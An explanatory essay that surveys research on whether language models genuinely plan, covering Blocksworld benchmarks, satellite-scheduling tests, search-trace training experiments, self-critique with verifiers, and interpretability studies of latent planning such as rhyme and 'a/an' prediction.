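2 × (the sum of depth(b) over all needed blocks) + 2(g − 1)

actions. You can achieve this by digging out each needed block, putting everything above it on the table, and building the new tower from the bottom up. A system that has learned this routine never has to compare two plans.

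The fourth set is a better test, because the usual routine no longer gives the shortest plan. Each tower contains two needed blocks, and the shortest plan moves the upper one straight onto the new tower before uncovering the lower one. Gemini found the shortest plan in five problems, including one with 72 towers, but its other 13 valid plans were 20% to 46% longer than necessary. Putting each upper block on the table and fetching it later would add two actions per tower, which would account for more than half of the extra length in 12 of those plans. Bohnet and colleagues also think Gemini fell back on a less efficient way of clearing the towers.

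This looks like the sliding back we would expect if models were echoing human plans, although the new arrangement is also harder. Gemini may also have had no reason to look for a better plan, since its prompt required only a correct one.

Bohnet and colleagues also rewrote the first three sets as problems about a graph, with no blocks, hands or towers. The table became a "root", and unstacking became detaching a "leaf node" from its "parent". Gemini solved 41 of the 124 rewritten problems, compared with 43 of the originals. Familiar words can't easily explain this result, though Gemini might have recognised the problems as Blocksworld, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did with random strings.

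The researchers considered two explanations of how Gemini finds its plans. It might work through the problem step by step, tracking where each block is. Or it might form an internal map in which blocks from the same tower lie close together, which would let it find the right tower without searching the list of facts. They favour the first explanation, mainly because successful plans took about 47 reasoning tokens per action, however long the plan was. The published summaries of its reasoning also list the blocks above each target in order.

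A steady 47 tokens per action is weak evidence for this, because a model that repeated "unstack, put down" without tracking anything would also write more for longer plans. Bohnet and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out repeated patterns. Still, to name the right blocks, Gemini had to work out which block stood on which from scattered facts, since nobody had written out the towers for it to copy.

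The failures on larger problems look more like a limit on planning or execution than imitation. In the third set, Gemini found the shortest plan for all 15 problems that needed 422 actions or fewer, but for only one of the 18 that needed more. Some of its answers to the hardest problems were not close to working, including one with 16 actions when the shortest possible plan had 1,614.

We can learn little about how Gemini plans from its win over two classical planners, which Bohnet and colleagues emphasise. They gave those planners only 60 seconds per problem, while Corrêa and colleagues allowed half an hour. Neither planner was designed specifically for Blocksworld, and programs designed for it can handle thousands of blocks in a second.

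### Checking actions and judging what is possible

A failed plan doesn't show which part of planning went wrong. The model may have wrongly predicted what an action does, or it may have predicted every action's effects correctly but failed to identify which actions lead to the goal. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) tested these skills separately by giving 1,040 questions of eight types to open models with up to 27 billion parameters. Huang also led the earlier fine-tuning study of Qwen2-7B. The table shows six of the question types.

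| Question | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| *Checking actions* | |
| What would this action change? | 46.0% |
| Which step of this plan is the first illegal one? | 45.5% |
| Which actions are legal now? | 15.5% |
| *Judging what is possible* | |
| Which fact can never become true? | 29.1% |
| Which fact must become true in every valid plan? | 24.5% |
| Which action can never become legal? | 2.9% |

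The researchers analysed the answers with a method from educational testing. It estimates each model's abilities and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The version that best balanced accuracy and simplicity had two abilities:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂).

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulties for those abilities, and σ converts each difference between ability and difficulty into a number between 0 and 1. Because the formula multiplies these two numbers, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If the numbers are 0.9 and 0.1, the model has a 9% chance of answering correctly.

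The first ability mostly concerns checking actions and their effects, and the second concerns what can be reached at all. The first improved greatly with size. The estimated effect of model size, on a logarithmic scale, was +4.34 for the first ability and only +0.07 for the second. Reasoning before answering raised the first by 1.81 and lowered the second by 0.39.

This resembles the difference between the two questions that Ghallab and colleagues say a planner must answer. The larger models were better at predicting what an action would do, but hardly any better at judging where a series of actions could lead. That would also explain why Huang's earlier fine-tuned model wrote plans for new domains that were legal but didn't reach the goal.

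Huang and colleagues then gave Qwen3.5-27B help with the questions about which facts can never become true. It scored 56.9% unaided and 70.0% when the prompt included a verified list of everything that could be reached. When they asked it to write a program to produce that list, its score fell to 35.4%, largely because its programs described the problem incorrectly. Whenever a program explored the right set of states, the final answer was correct. So the model was good at using the results of a search but bad at doing the search itself or writing a program to do it.

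These failures look more like limited planning than imitation. Showing that a fact can never become true may require checking a huge number of states. A model that only imitated human plans might fail on the same questions, but imitation wouldn't readily explain why models got so much better at predicting the effects of actions in a stated problem.

The second ability may partly reflect how well models come up with candidate answers. The questions that depended on it most were generally also those where models gained most from being offered answers to choose from. When models had to name an action that can never become legal, accuracy was about 3%, compared with 63% when they only had to answer yes or no about a given action. Guessing would get half of the yes-or-no questions right, but the difference still suggests that much of the difficulty was in coming up with a candidate. The study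 also doesn't show whether the second ability is equally flat in Gemini 3.1 Pro or other models far larger than 27 billion parameters.

### Planning for satellites

Blocksworld problems state every fact and give each action a definite effect. Practical tasks involve more searching for information and often have no single right answer. *AstroReason-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on scheduling work for spacecraft. The models could look up orbits, run programs, and add or remove actions in a schedule. The software reported when an action broke a constraint. The models had up to two hours for each of 25 cases.

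| Task | Best specialised method | Best language model |
|---|---|---|
| Share antenna time between space missions (unmet requests, 0 is best) | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Keep returning to the same sites (average gap) | 13.65 hours | 18.83 hours |
| Photograph large regions (area covered) | 3% | 11% |
| Photograph sites from two angles (sites completed) | 0% | 18% |
| Keep distant ground stations connected (time available) | 0% | 7% |

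The specialised methods did better on the two tasks that mainly reward trying many combinations. Language models did better on the other three, but their scores were low and the methods they beat were weak. The researchers hadn't carefully tuned the methods they wrote for those tasks, and gave each run about 20 minutes.

In the last task, nearly every model looked for one satellite visible from both ground stations at once. The Earth's curvature usually makes that impossible over such distances. DeepSeek V3.2 found no such satellite and concluded that the task couldn't be done. Kat Coder Pro found that it could pass the signal from satellite to satellite, and did so in two of its five cases.

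Most models may have failed to move beyond a single satellite because it was a familiar answer, which would be a kind of imitation. But someone who has never thought about satellite networks might well start with the same idea, and a planner with limited imagination could stop there.

Models also acted before finding out the facts they needed. A satellite photographs a region by sweeping along strips of ground, so the strips should follow its path. Claude Sonnet 4.5 laid out five strips over the Bay of Bengal without checking where the satellites would fly. When the researchers made it write a plan first and gave it a hint about dividing up the region, it reasoned that the satellites would travel mainly north–south. It turned the strips to match, and its coverage rose from zero to 8%. So Claude already had the relevant knowledge but hadn't used it.

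Wang and colleagues tested mostly small, inexpensive models and call their results a probable lower bound. They also ran only five cases per task, so the ranking of the models isn't reliable.

### Sixteen hours of work

These low scores seem to conflict with the long tasks that models now complete elsewhere. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The tasks are mostly in software, and their length is measured by how long they take skilled people. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, although a correction that March lowered recent models' figures by up to 20%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) gave at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR's tasks do not give reliable measurements beyond 16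 hours.

The two sets of results aren't directly comparable. METR tested stronger models and measured how often they completed a task, while most scores in *AstroReason-Bench* measure how good a schedule is. METR's times also measure how long a person would need for a task, not how many steps ahead the model looked.

A model can complete a long task by correcting its mistakes, without planning far ahead. Suppose a task has 100 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. If it can't check its work, it will finish without a mistake only 0.6% of the time. But if it notices each error and gets one more try at that step, with the same chance of success, it will finish 78% of the time, even though its foresight hasn't improved. Programmers work this way when they run their code, read the error message and fix the line it points to.

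This only works if mistakes show up and can be undone. The satellite software reported broken constraints, so it gave no error for strips that run in the wrong direction, even though these give the satellites few chances to take a picture. A model that waits for an error message will never detect that its whole approach is poor. Some models also filled up a satellite's storage with pictures because they hadn't scheduled enough time to send them down. Avoiding this required planning the transmissions before taking the pictures.

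The two-angle photographs tested the models' foresight. A picture is useless unless the satellites take a second one from a suitable angle soon enough, so choosing the best single picture each time doesn't work. The successful models wrote programs to search for suitable pairs and scheduled both pictures together. This is planning by most definitions, although a program did the searching.

To measure planning in long tasks, testers could withhold feedback until the end, or include steps that can't be undone. A model that relied on fixing its mistakes would then do much worse, while one that had planned ahead would be less affected. Testers could also check whether a model's first attempt allowed for a constraint that only mattered later.

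### Which failures point to imitation?

Plans that repeat a familiar pattern after the problem has changed suggest imitation. Examples include Qwen-Coder's plan with the wrong blocks and o1-preview's complete plans for impossible goals. Gemini 3 Pro's needlessly long plans for towers with two needed blocks are weaker evidence, because they were valid and Gemini sometimes found the shortest plan.

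Gemini's failures on very long problems look more like limited planning than imitation. It found the shortest plan for nearly every smaller problem in the same set, and it did about as well when the problems used a graph instead of blocks. Huang and colleagues' results also suggest limited planning, since their models got better at predicting the effects of actions but not at exploring where those actions could lead.

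The Hanoi collapse and the single-satellite mistake each fit both explanations. In Hanoi, the bigger puzzles are also less familiar, and the collapse may have more to do with careful copying than with either explanation. The clearest signs of imitation come from outdated models, perhaps partly because researchers have mostly tested newer ones by making problems bigger. A large set of altered puzzles, each as hard as the original, would be a fairer test of whether newer models still fall back on the familiar answer.

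## Does the written reasoning do the planning?

A reasoning model writes a trace before it gives its plan, and the trace often reads like somebody searching for one. Kambhampati and colleagues reproduce part of a trace that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for a Mystery Blocksworld problem, in which D is on C and the goal is to have C on A. The trace lists the starting facts, tries several actions, breaks off with "Wait", and eventually reaches a valid four-action plan. It then goes through the plan again, noting which facts each action requires and changes.

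If R1 found its plan in the way this text suggests, it was planning. Kambhampati and colleagues doubt that it did. They argue that text can resemble a person's rough work without serving the same purpose, and that R1 may write "aha" and "wait" only because people do. Outsiders can't easily check, because R1's traces run to pages of loose English, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't show their models' full traces. In the summaries that Bohnet and colleagues got from Gemini 3 Pro, one passage has the model about to start tracing a stack, and the next already lists the seven blocks it has to clear, leaving out any lookups in between.

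### What would be missing?

Suppose a model has learned from many examples what a written search looks like. Given a new problem, it writes out a search in which every step is correct and takes its plan from the result. What does this process lack that planning requires?

A model that carries out the steps of a search has searched, even if it learned them by imitation. For some activities, a good enough imitation is the activity itself. A child who imitates the steps of long division on new numbers has divided them, although an actor who imitates a surgeon hasn't operated on anyone. Searching is like long division because it consists of steps on symbols. A classical planner also follows steps that somebody else devised, without understanding why they work.

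So I think nothing is missing in the case as described, and a critic has to deny that real models fit the description. The critic could argue that the steps are wrong for the problem at hand, that they are correct only on problems like the training examples, or that the plan doesn't depend on them. An accountant, for example, could fill a page with sums to impress a client and then write down a total he had guessed. Researchers can test for each of these failures.

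### Chain of Thoughtlessness

The earliest tests used ordinary language models prompted to reason. In chain-of-thought prompting, the prompt includes solved examples with the reasoning written out, and the model is supposed to apply the same reasoning to a new problem. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, tried this on some of the easiest Blocksworld problems, in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single tower. Their examples used towers of two and three blocks, and the 261 test problems had up to 20 blocks.

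| What the prompt added to the problem | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| Examples giving the state before and after each action | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| Examples of clearing the table and rebuilding | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Examples of building one tower from the table | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

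The third prompt teaches a method that applies to any planning problem, but it hardly helped GPT-4 and made the other two models worse. Stechly and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns in the examples and had not learned a procedure from them. They write that only the most specific prompt kept anything like the full gain. Their figures don't quite support this, because GPT-4 did nearly as well with the general clear-and-rebuild procedure, and Claude did better with it.

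Stechly and colleagues' better evidence is that accuracy fell sharply as the towers grew taller than the ones in the examples, even though adding a tenth block takes the same method as adding a third. They also argue that small errors adding up can't explain such declines. Their evidence comes from a separate task, simplifying long arithmetic expressions, which five models failed despite answering every possible one-step sum correctly. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a sum presented alone doesn't require the model to find the right bracket in a long expression and copy out the rest.

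They also tested examples with faulty reasoning. When GPT-4 Turbo had to say whether a coin was still heads up after several people had or hadn't flipped it, it scored 56% unaided, 99% with correct examples and 97% with incorrect ones. When it had to join the last letters of a list of words, the scores were 10%, 51% and 48%. Most of the improvement evidently didn't depend on the reasoning in the examples being correct.

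None of these models had been trained to search. Even the correct examples showed a single sequence of steps without wrong turns. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) argues that such examples are poorly suited to planning, because a planner often has to explore several paths and backtrack from some.

### Training on records of search

Two groups tried showing models the exploring as well. Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A*, trained small transformers on records of A\*, a standard search algorithm. In a maze, A\* keeps a list of cells that it could explore next. For each cell n it adds the number of steps from the start, g(n), to an estimate of the steps still needed, h(n):

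f(n) = g(n) + h(n).

The estimate is the distance to the goal, ignoring walls. A\* explores the cell with the lowest total, adds that cell's open neighbours to the list, and repeats this until it reaches the goal. Because the estimate is never too high, A\* always finds a shortest path.

Here is a record from a maze of nine cells, with the start at (0, 2) and the goal at (1, 0):

| Step | Cell | Steps so far | Estimate to goal |
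|---|---|---|---|
| Add to list | (0, 2) | 0 | 3 |
| Explore | (0, 2) | 0 | 3 |
| Add to list | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Explore | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Add to list | (0, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| Add to list | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Explore | (0, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| Add to list | (1, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| Explore | (1, 0) | 3 | 0 |

The path is (0, 2), (0, 1), (0, 0), (1, 0). A published plan would contain only those four cells, while the record also includes (1, 1), which A\* considered but did not use.

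Lehnert and colleagues trained some models to write only the path through a maze and others to write the record of A\*'s search before the path. On new mazes, the models trained with records did much better when training examples were scarce, and their performance fell less as the mazes grew. On more than 90% of the test mazes, the models trained with records wrote thousands of tokens without departing from what A\* would have done. That meets the first requirement, correct steps on a new problem, at least for mazes of the kind the models had trained on.

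The search records mattered less in Sokoban. A model with 45 million parameters solved 90.3% of 200 new puzzles after training on solutions alone and 92.5% after training on records too. The largest solution-only model, with 757 million parameters, solved 96.5%, so a bigger network could apparently make up for not writing out its search.

Lehnert and colleagues then had the 45-million-parameter model write 32 attempts at each training puzzle, and fine-tuned it on its shortest successful searches. After three rounds, the model, which they named Searchformer, found shortest solutions to 93.7% of the test puzzles. When it did, its searches were on average 26.8% shorter than those of A\*. This is evidence against mere copying, since the shorter searches weren't in the original records. Kambhampati and colleagues object to any suggestion that Searchformer had improved on A\*, which provably finds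 shortest paths. Their objection is fair, because Searchformer saves steps by giving up that guarantee. But people who get good at a puzzle also give up that guarantee when they stop considering moves that rarely work.

The other group, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), trained a model on failed searches as well as successful ones in *Stream of Search (SoS)*. They used Countdown, a game of combining numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With 74, 24, 36 and 44 and a target of 18, one solution is 74 − 44 = 30, then 36 − 24 = 12, then 30 − 12 = 18. The researchers wrote 12 simple search programs and recorded 500,000 of the programs' attempts as text, including the dead ends and the returns to earlier positions. Only 57% of those attempts reached the target. They trained a second model on 500,000 solutions with no dead ends or backtracking.

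The model trained on the messy records solved 51.3% of new problems, and the one trained on clean solutions solved 25.7%, although its training data contained almost twice as many correct answers. Unlike the search programs, the first model had to do all the arithmetic itself, and it made about two errors per search. It didn't consistently follow any one of the 12 programs. After further training on its own successes, it solved about 36% of a set of problems that a program had failed to solve when the researchers built the training data, and about 4% of a set that none of the 12 could solve. The programs were crude, so outperforming them isn't impressive, but the model can't have copied those solutions from them.

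In Countdown, the model must be solving the problem in the trace. A problem counted as solved if a correct sequence of sums appeared anywhere in the trace, so there was no separate answer that the model could have produced without it. In a maze, the model writes the path after the trace and could in principle ignore the trace when it does so.

### Traces from the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested whether the written reasoning does the planning. They trained transformers with about 380 million parameters on 500,000 mazes of 30 by 30 cells, each followed by a record of an A\* search and a path. They also wrote a validator that checks each record step by step and reports the first step that breaks the rules of A\*.

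One model wrote a valid path for 79.9% of new mazes of the kind it had trained on, and 97.7% of those paths came after a valid trace. Valmeekam and colleagues stress that some valid paths came after invalid traces, but few did. The link between valid traces and valid paths was weaker on harder problems. In a separate run with fewer and shorter training examples, the model solved only 16.2% of the mazes that needed the longest searches, and barely half of those solutions came after a valid trace.

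The researchers then shuffled the traces, so that each maze was paired with its correct path but with the search trace from a different maze. If models benefit from traces because they learn to search, this should have made them perform far worse.

| Training text | Same kind of maze | Mazes with long corridors | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Correct traces, then paths | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
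| Swapped traces, then paths | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% |

The model trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid one. It typically started exploring from a cell that wasn't the start, or walked through a wall, and then wrote a correct path. A second pair of models, trained on mazes with loops and scattered walls, differed even more. The one trained on correct traces solved 56.2% of new mazes of that kind, and the one trained on swapped traces solved 89.1%. The advantage persisted when the researchers repeated the training from a different random starting point.

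Accuracy dipped when only some of the traces were swapped. Valmeekam and colleagues take this as a sign that models need traces with a consistent pattern, whatever the traces mean. Another possible reason is that a model trained on the mixture can't distinguish the traces it should use from those it should ignore.

Reinforcement learning made the mismatch worse. When the researchers rewarded correct paths, accuracy rose from 83.3% to 99.5% for the model trained on swapped traces and from 79.9% to 89.6% for the model trained on correct traces. On the mazes with scattered walls, the accuracy of the model trained on correct traces rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its valid paths that followed a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Developers train reasoning models with the same kind of reward, so they can't assume that better answers come with sounder reasoning.

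A model trained on correct traces solved only five of 100 empty grids, which had no maze between the start and the goal. It often kept writing until it reached the 32,000-token limit. This may be the most damaging result for the idea that these models had learned A\*, because an empty grid would be easy for a system that had learned to search. The model had learned to write searches of a particular kind of maze, so it fails the condition that the steps be correct on unfamiliar problems.

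### What the swapped traces show

A search of the wrong maze can't locate a path through the right one, so the model with swapped traces must have worked out its paths in some other way. When a network writes each new token, it can draw on its internal activity at all the earlier ones. Useful work could therefore go on behind useless words, and some of it might be unwritten planning. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest something else, that a trace is an addition to the prompt which the model has learned to write for itself. For a task T, there may be some added text A such that

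P(the model solves T, given T and A) > P(the model solves T, given T alone).

This does not require A to mean anything to a reader. People who attack language models have found gibberish that changes a model's answer when added to a request.

However, the experiment doesn't show that a model with correct traces ignores them. When the model with correct traces wrote a trace that followed all the rules and reached the goal, the path it then gave matched the one in the trace about five times in six. The model could usually be reading its path off the trace, or it could be working out the two separately and usually getting the same result.

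A larger language model, the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B, also behaved differently when the researchers fine-tuned it on 50,000 mazes with traces in plain English.

| Training text for Qwen3-8B | Same kind of maze | Mazes with long corridors | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Correct traces, then paths | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| Swapped traces, then paths | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

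Valmeekam and colleagues call these results largely consistent with the others, because the model trained on swapped traces did far better than Qwen3-8B without fine-tuning. But the model trained only on paths also did far better, and adding swapped traces didn't improve on it. Correct traces did help in mazes with long corridors, where every correct path came after a valid trace. The researchers suspect that Qwen had already been trained on mazes. Even so, it is the only model in the study that resembles the ones people use, and the content of the traces affected how well it did.

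Other researchers have removed or corrupted parts of traces. Kambhampati and colleagues report that Dualformer, a successor to Searchformer, became more accurate when steps were cut from the A\* records before training. They say that cutting steps destroys the meaning of a trace. I don't think it does, since a trace with missing steps still describes the same maze. They also describe a study of mathematics and programming in which a small model improved greatly after training on traces full of wrong calculations. This is closer to the experiment with swapped mazes, but the study compared the model with one that had no such training, so the correct answers at the end of the traces could account for much of the gain.

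These experiments all change the traces a model learns from. To find out whether a plan depends on a trace, researchers would need to change the trace while the model is answering. For example, they could give the model a maze with two equally short routes, let it write a correct search that ends on the left-hand route, and then replace that search with an equally correct one that ends on the right-hand route. If the model then gives the right-hand route as its answer, it is using the trace.

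A reasoning trace can help a model even if people can't follow it. DeepSeek's first reasoning model, R1-Zero, wrote in a mixture of English and Chinese. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, its answers got worse when DeepSeek retrained it to write readable English. In an experiment by the same group, people who saw a model's trace, or a summary of it, became more willing to accept its answer, even when the answer was wrong.

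### Checking its own plans

A trace can also contain checking, as R1's did when it reviewed its four actions. Checking a plan is easier than finding one, so a model that could check reliably could produce good plans even if most of its guesses were bad, by discarding the ones that fail.

In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) had GPT-4 write plans and then judge them. It approved many faulty plans, and this setup did worse than one in which an external validator checked them. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024), from the same group, tested separately whether models could judge an answer, explain its faults and use the explanation. They did badly at all three, and a model that criticised itself often ended up with worse answers than its first guesses.

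In December 2025, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported the opposite in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*. They had a model write a plan, then prompted the same model to check it one action at a time, stating whether the preconditions held and what the next state would be. If the model found a fault, they added the plan and the criticism to the prompt for another attempt, up to ten times. They used VAL to check only the model's final plan.

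| Problems | Model | First plan valid | Valid after self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49.8% | 89.3% |
| Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68% | 89.5% |
| Blocksworld, 3 to 7 blocks | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 57.2% | 79.5% |
| Deliveries by truck and plane, up to 8 packages | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 18.9% | 32.8% |

All these models date from 2024, before reasoning models became common. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model, didn't improve at all in Blocksworld, so the method needs a model that can already follow the rules fairly well. In some Blocksworld runs, the models had a little outside help, because the prompt included example critiques whose verdicts the researchers had confirmed with a validator.

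Part of the gain comes from having more attempts. If Gemini's attempts were independent and each had a 49.8% chance of success, a perfect judge would find a valid plan within three attempts 87% of the time. But extra attempts only help a model that can tell a good plan from a bad one. When Gemini checked each Blocksworld plan five times and took a majority vote, it did almost as well as with a real validator.

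The two sets of results don't really conflict, because Bohnet and colleagues used newer models and had them write down the state after every action. A model that does this is working out whether the actions fit the situation, which echoing leaves out. It also answers part of the doubt about traces, since a wrong verdict on a plan would have led the model to rewrite a good plan or stop at a bad one.

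### A model and a verifier

Kambhampati's group instead concluded from the early failures that something other than the language model should check its plans. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) proposes that the model suggest candidate plans and that external verifiers check them. If a plan fails, the verifiers can report the fault, and the model tries again. The verifiers will reject every faulty plan if they are sound and have an accurate description of the problem. Even then, the model may never suggest a valid plan.

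As the title indicates, the group thinks the model in this arrangement isn't planning. But the verifier isn't planning either, by the usual standard. VAL can reject every bad plan for the Sussman anomaly, but it will never produce the step of unstacking C. If neither part plans, yet together they keep producing valid plans, then the whole system must be doing the planning.

I think that is right, but the parts can contribute very unequally. With three blocks there are 18 possible actions, so there are about 34 million sequences of six. Only one of them solves the Sussman anomaly. A program that suggested sequences at random would need about 34 million tries on average, and it would be fair to say that the verifier did everything that mattered. If a language model finds the solution in three tries, it has ruled out nearly all of the 34 million before the verifier checks anything. Comparing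 the number of tries a model needs with the number random guessing needs gives a rough measure of the model's share. This measure can't distinguish a memorized answer from one the model worked out, so the problems have to be new.

A verifier that only accepts or rejects a plan contributes less than one that identifies the error, for example that block A isn't clear at the third action. GPT-4 had this more specific feedback when it repaired most of its failed Blocksworld plans.

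In other systems, a program also decides where to look next. In Tree of Thoughts, a language model suggests possible next steps and a search program keeps track of the branches. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (2026) works through a Blocksworld example in which each branch is a partial plan and an external simulator tests whether it reaches the goal. The program does the searching here, because it chooses which branch to extend and when to go back. In Stream of Search, the model makes those choices itself as it writes.

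Training can change how planning is divided between the model and the verifier. Kambhampati and colleagues mention a saying attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, that intelligence consists in shifting the test part of generate-and-test into the generator, and they describe reinforcement learning with a verifier in the same terms. If they're right, a model that has absorbed enough of the test should need fewer suggestions and do more of the planning itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to doing all of it in Corrêa and colleagues' tests, where VAL only judged its finished plans.

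## Do models settle on a goal before writing towards it?

A correct plan can come from search, a learned policy or memory, and the plan alone often doesn't show which. Asking the model isn't a reliable way to find out. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. It answered 95 and explained that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as schools teach. But they found that one group of components inside the model had estimated the rough size of the sum, another had worked out its last digit, and the model had combined the two.

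Researchers can study directly how a model produces its text, because they can read and change the numbers it computes. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for that token. A probe is a small program that learns to predict something from the activations, such as a word the model will write later. If the probe succeeds, the information is in the activations, but the model may not be using it. To check, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes. In patching, they copy in activations from the same model reading a different text. In steering, they strengthen or weaken a pattern associated with a particular word or idea.

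Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a more elaborate method. They trained a more readable substitute for parts of Claude, made of 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable concept. When Claude correctly continued "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", features for Texas were active, although the word Texas appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped these for California features, Claude answered "Sacramento". Claude was therefore working out the state first. The researchers also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so recalling an answer and working it out can both contribute to the same word.

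### Predictable words and planned words

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) explains why a successful probe doesn't prove that a model is planning. Suppose a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. While it writes 4, a probe could predict that 10 is coming. But the model only has to add 2 each time. It hasn't chosen 10 in advance, and it doesn't write 6 and 8 in order to get there. Similarly, if a model recites the textbook solution to the Sussman anomaly, a probe might find signs of the last step, "stack A on B", while the model is still writing the first, only because the model has memorised the passage.

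*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two reasons why a model's activations might help with later words. In pre-caching, the model computes something that doesn't help with the present word but will be useful later. With breadcrumbs, what the model computes for the present word also happens to help later. For example, a model writing a cake recipe has to represent "cake" to write "flour", and the same representation helps it write "oven" three lines later, which it can do without having decided on "oven" in advance.

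A plan doesn't fit neatly into either category because it is useful both now and later. If a model has already settled on a later word, that choice should affect the words leading up to it. To show this, researchers have to change the model's representation of the later word and see whether the earlier words change.

In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) use a looser standard and count it as planning if they can decode upcoming text from a model's activations before the model writes it. They took the activations of a small Llama model at the break between two paragraphs and tried to reconstruct the next paragraph. Their better method scored 0.55 for similarity to the real paragraph, compared with 0.20 for text generated with no information about it and 0.50 for text generated from its first five tokens. In a second model, Gemma 2 9B, the next paragraph's topic was hardly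 detectable until the break itself. They acknowledge that a complex enough probe might indicate plans that aren't there.

Probes detect even less in ordinary prose when they have to predict exact words. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tried this on three models and found that, at eight tokens ahead, their probes did no better than guessing from word frequencies. Researchers who look for latent planning therefore mostly study rhyming verse, where a line has to end on a particular sound.

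### "Rabbit"

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". Claude continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated these features. The researchers had expected Claude to improvise, writing sensible words until it reached the end of the line and only then choosing a rhyme.

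The researchers then changed these features to see whether Claude was using them. When they suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote that the man's hunger was "a powerful habit". The new line also dropped the word "like", which the original needed to lead up to a comparison with a rabbit. Lindsey and colleagues traced this effect to the "rabbit" features, which had promoted features for making comparisons.

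They also tried adding words that Claude hadn't considered. After a first line ending in "gentle light", Claude would normally have written about "the peaceful night". When they added features for "green", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote about "the path of a lone white rabbit". In 25 randomly chosen poems, Claude ended the line with the added word 70% of the time, although one of the successes they print ends in "hare". In the "rabbit" couplet, replacing the planned word worked at the line break but at no other token.

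These lines no longer rhyme, but they make sense and build up to their last word. Claude is very unlikely to have been reciting a couplet from its training text, since few couplets end in "light" and "green". So this is good evidence that Claude can settle on a word and then write towards it.

How often this happens is less clear. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Their features may have missed some planned words, or Claude may sometimes improvise. Their methods gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those. Claude's weights are private, so nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment on the same model.

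### "An accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen turned this result into a definition that researchers can test on other models. Suppose a model has read n tokens. It is engaged in latent planning if it has an internal representation of some word t that does two things:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to write t at position n + k, where k is greater than 1, so t isn't simply the next token.
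- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to write words before t that make t fit.

The sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" shows why they require both conditions. A model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and that representation may cause it to write "Austin" two tokens later. But the model would write "is" anyway, so the representation doesn't shape the word in between.

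In the paper's main test, a model has to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an", but only because the word after it will be "accountant". The test uses 458 descriptions of jobs and objects. A model that always answered "a" would be right for 77% of them, so the 105 that need "an" are the informative ones.

Hanna and Ameisen tested how five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models choose between "a" and "an". The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always wrote "a". The middle two did better, and the largest, with 14 billion, got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Features for words like "accountant" were active before the model chose the article. When the researchers switched these features off, "an" became less likely. When they made the features five times as strong in cases where a model had failed, "an" became much more likely, even in the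 middle two models. Neither change had much effect on "a", which the models seem to write by default.

One objection is that a model might store "an accountant" as a single phrase, in which case it would have nothing to plan. Hanna and Ameisen reply with another task. If there were five dogs and four went away, the model should write "there is 1", and "is 1" is much less likely to be a stored phrase. Some of the smaller models could work out that one dog remained but didn't use that answer in time to choose the verb, so they wrote "there are 1 dog".

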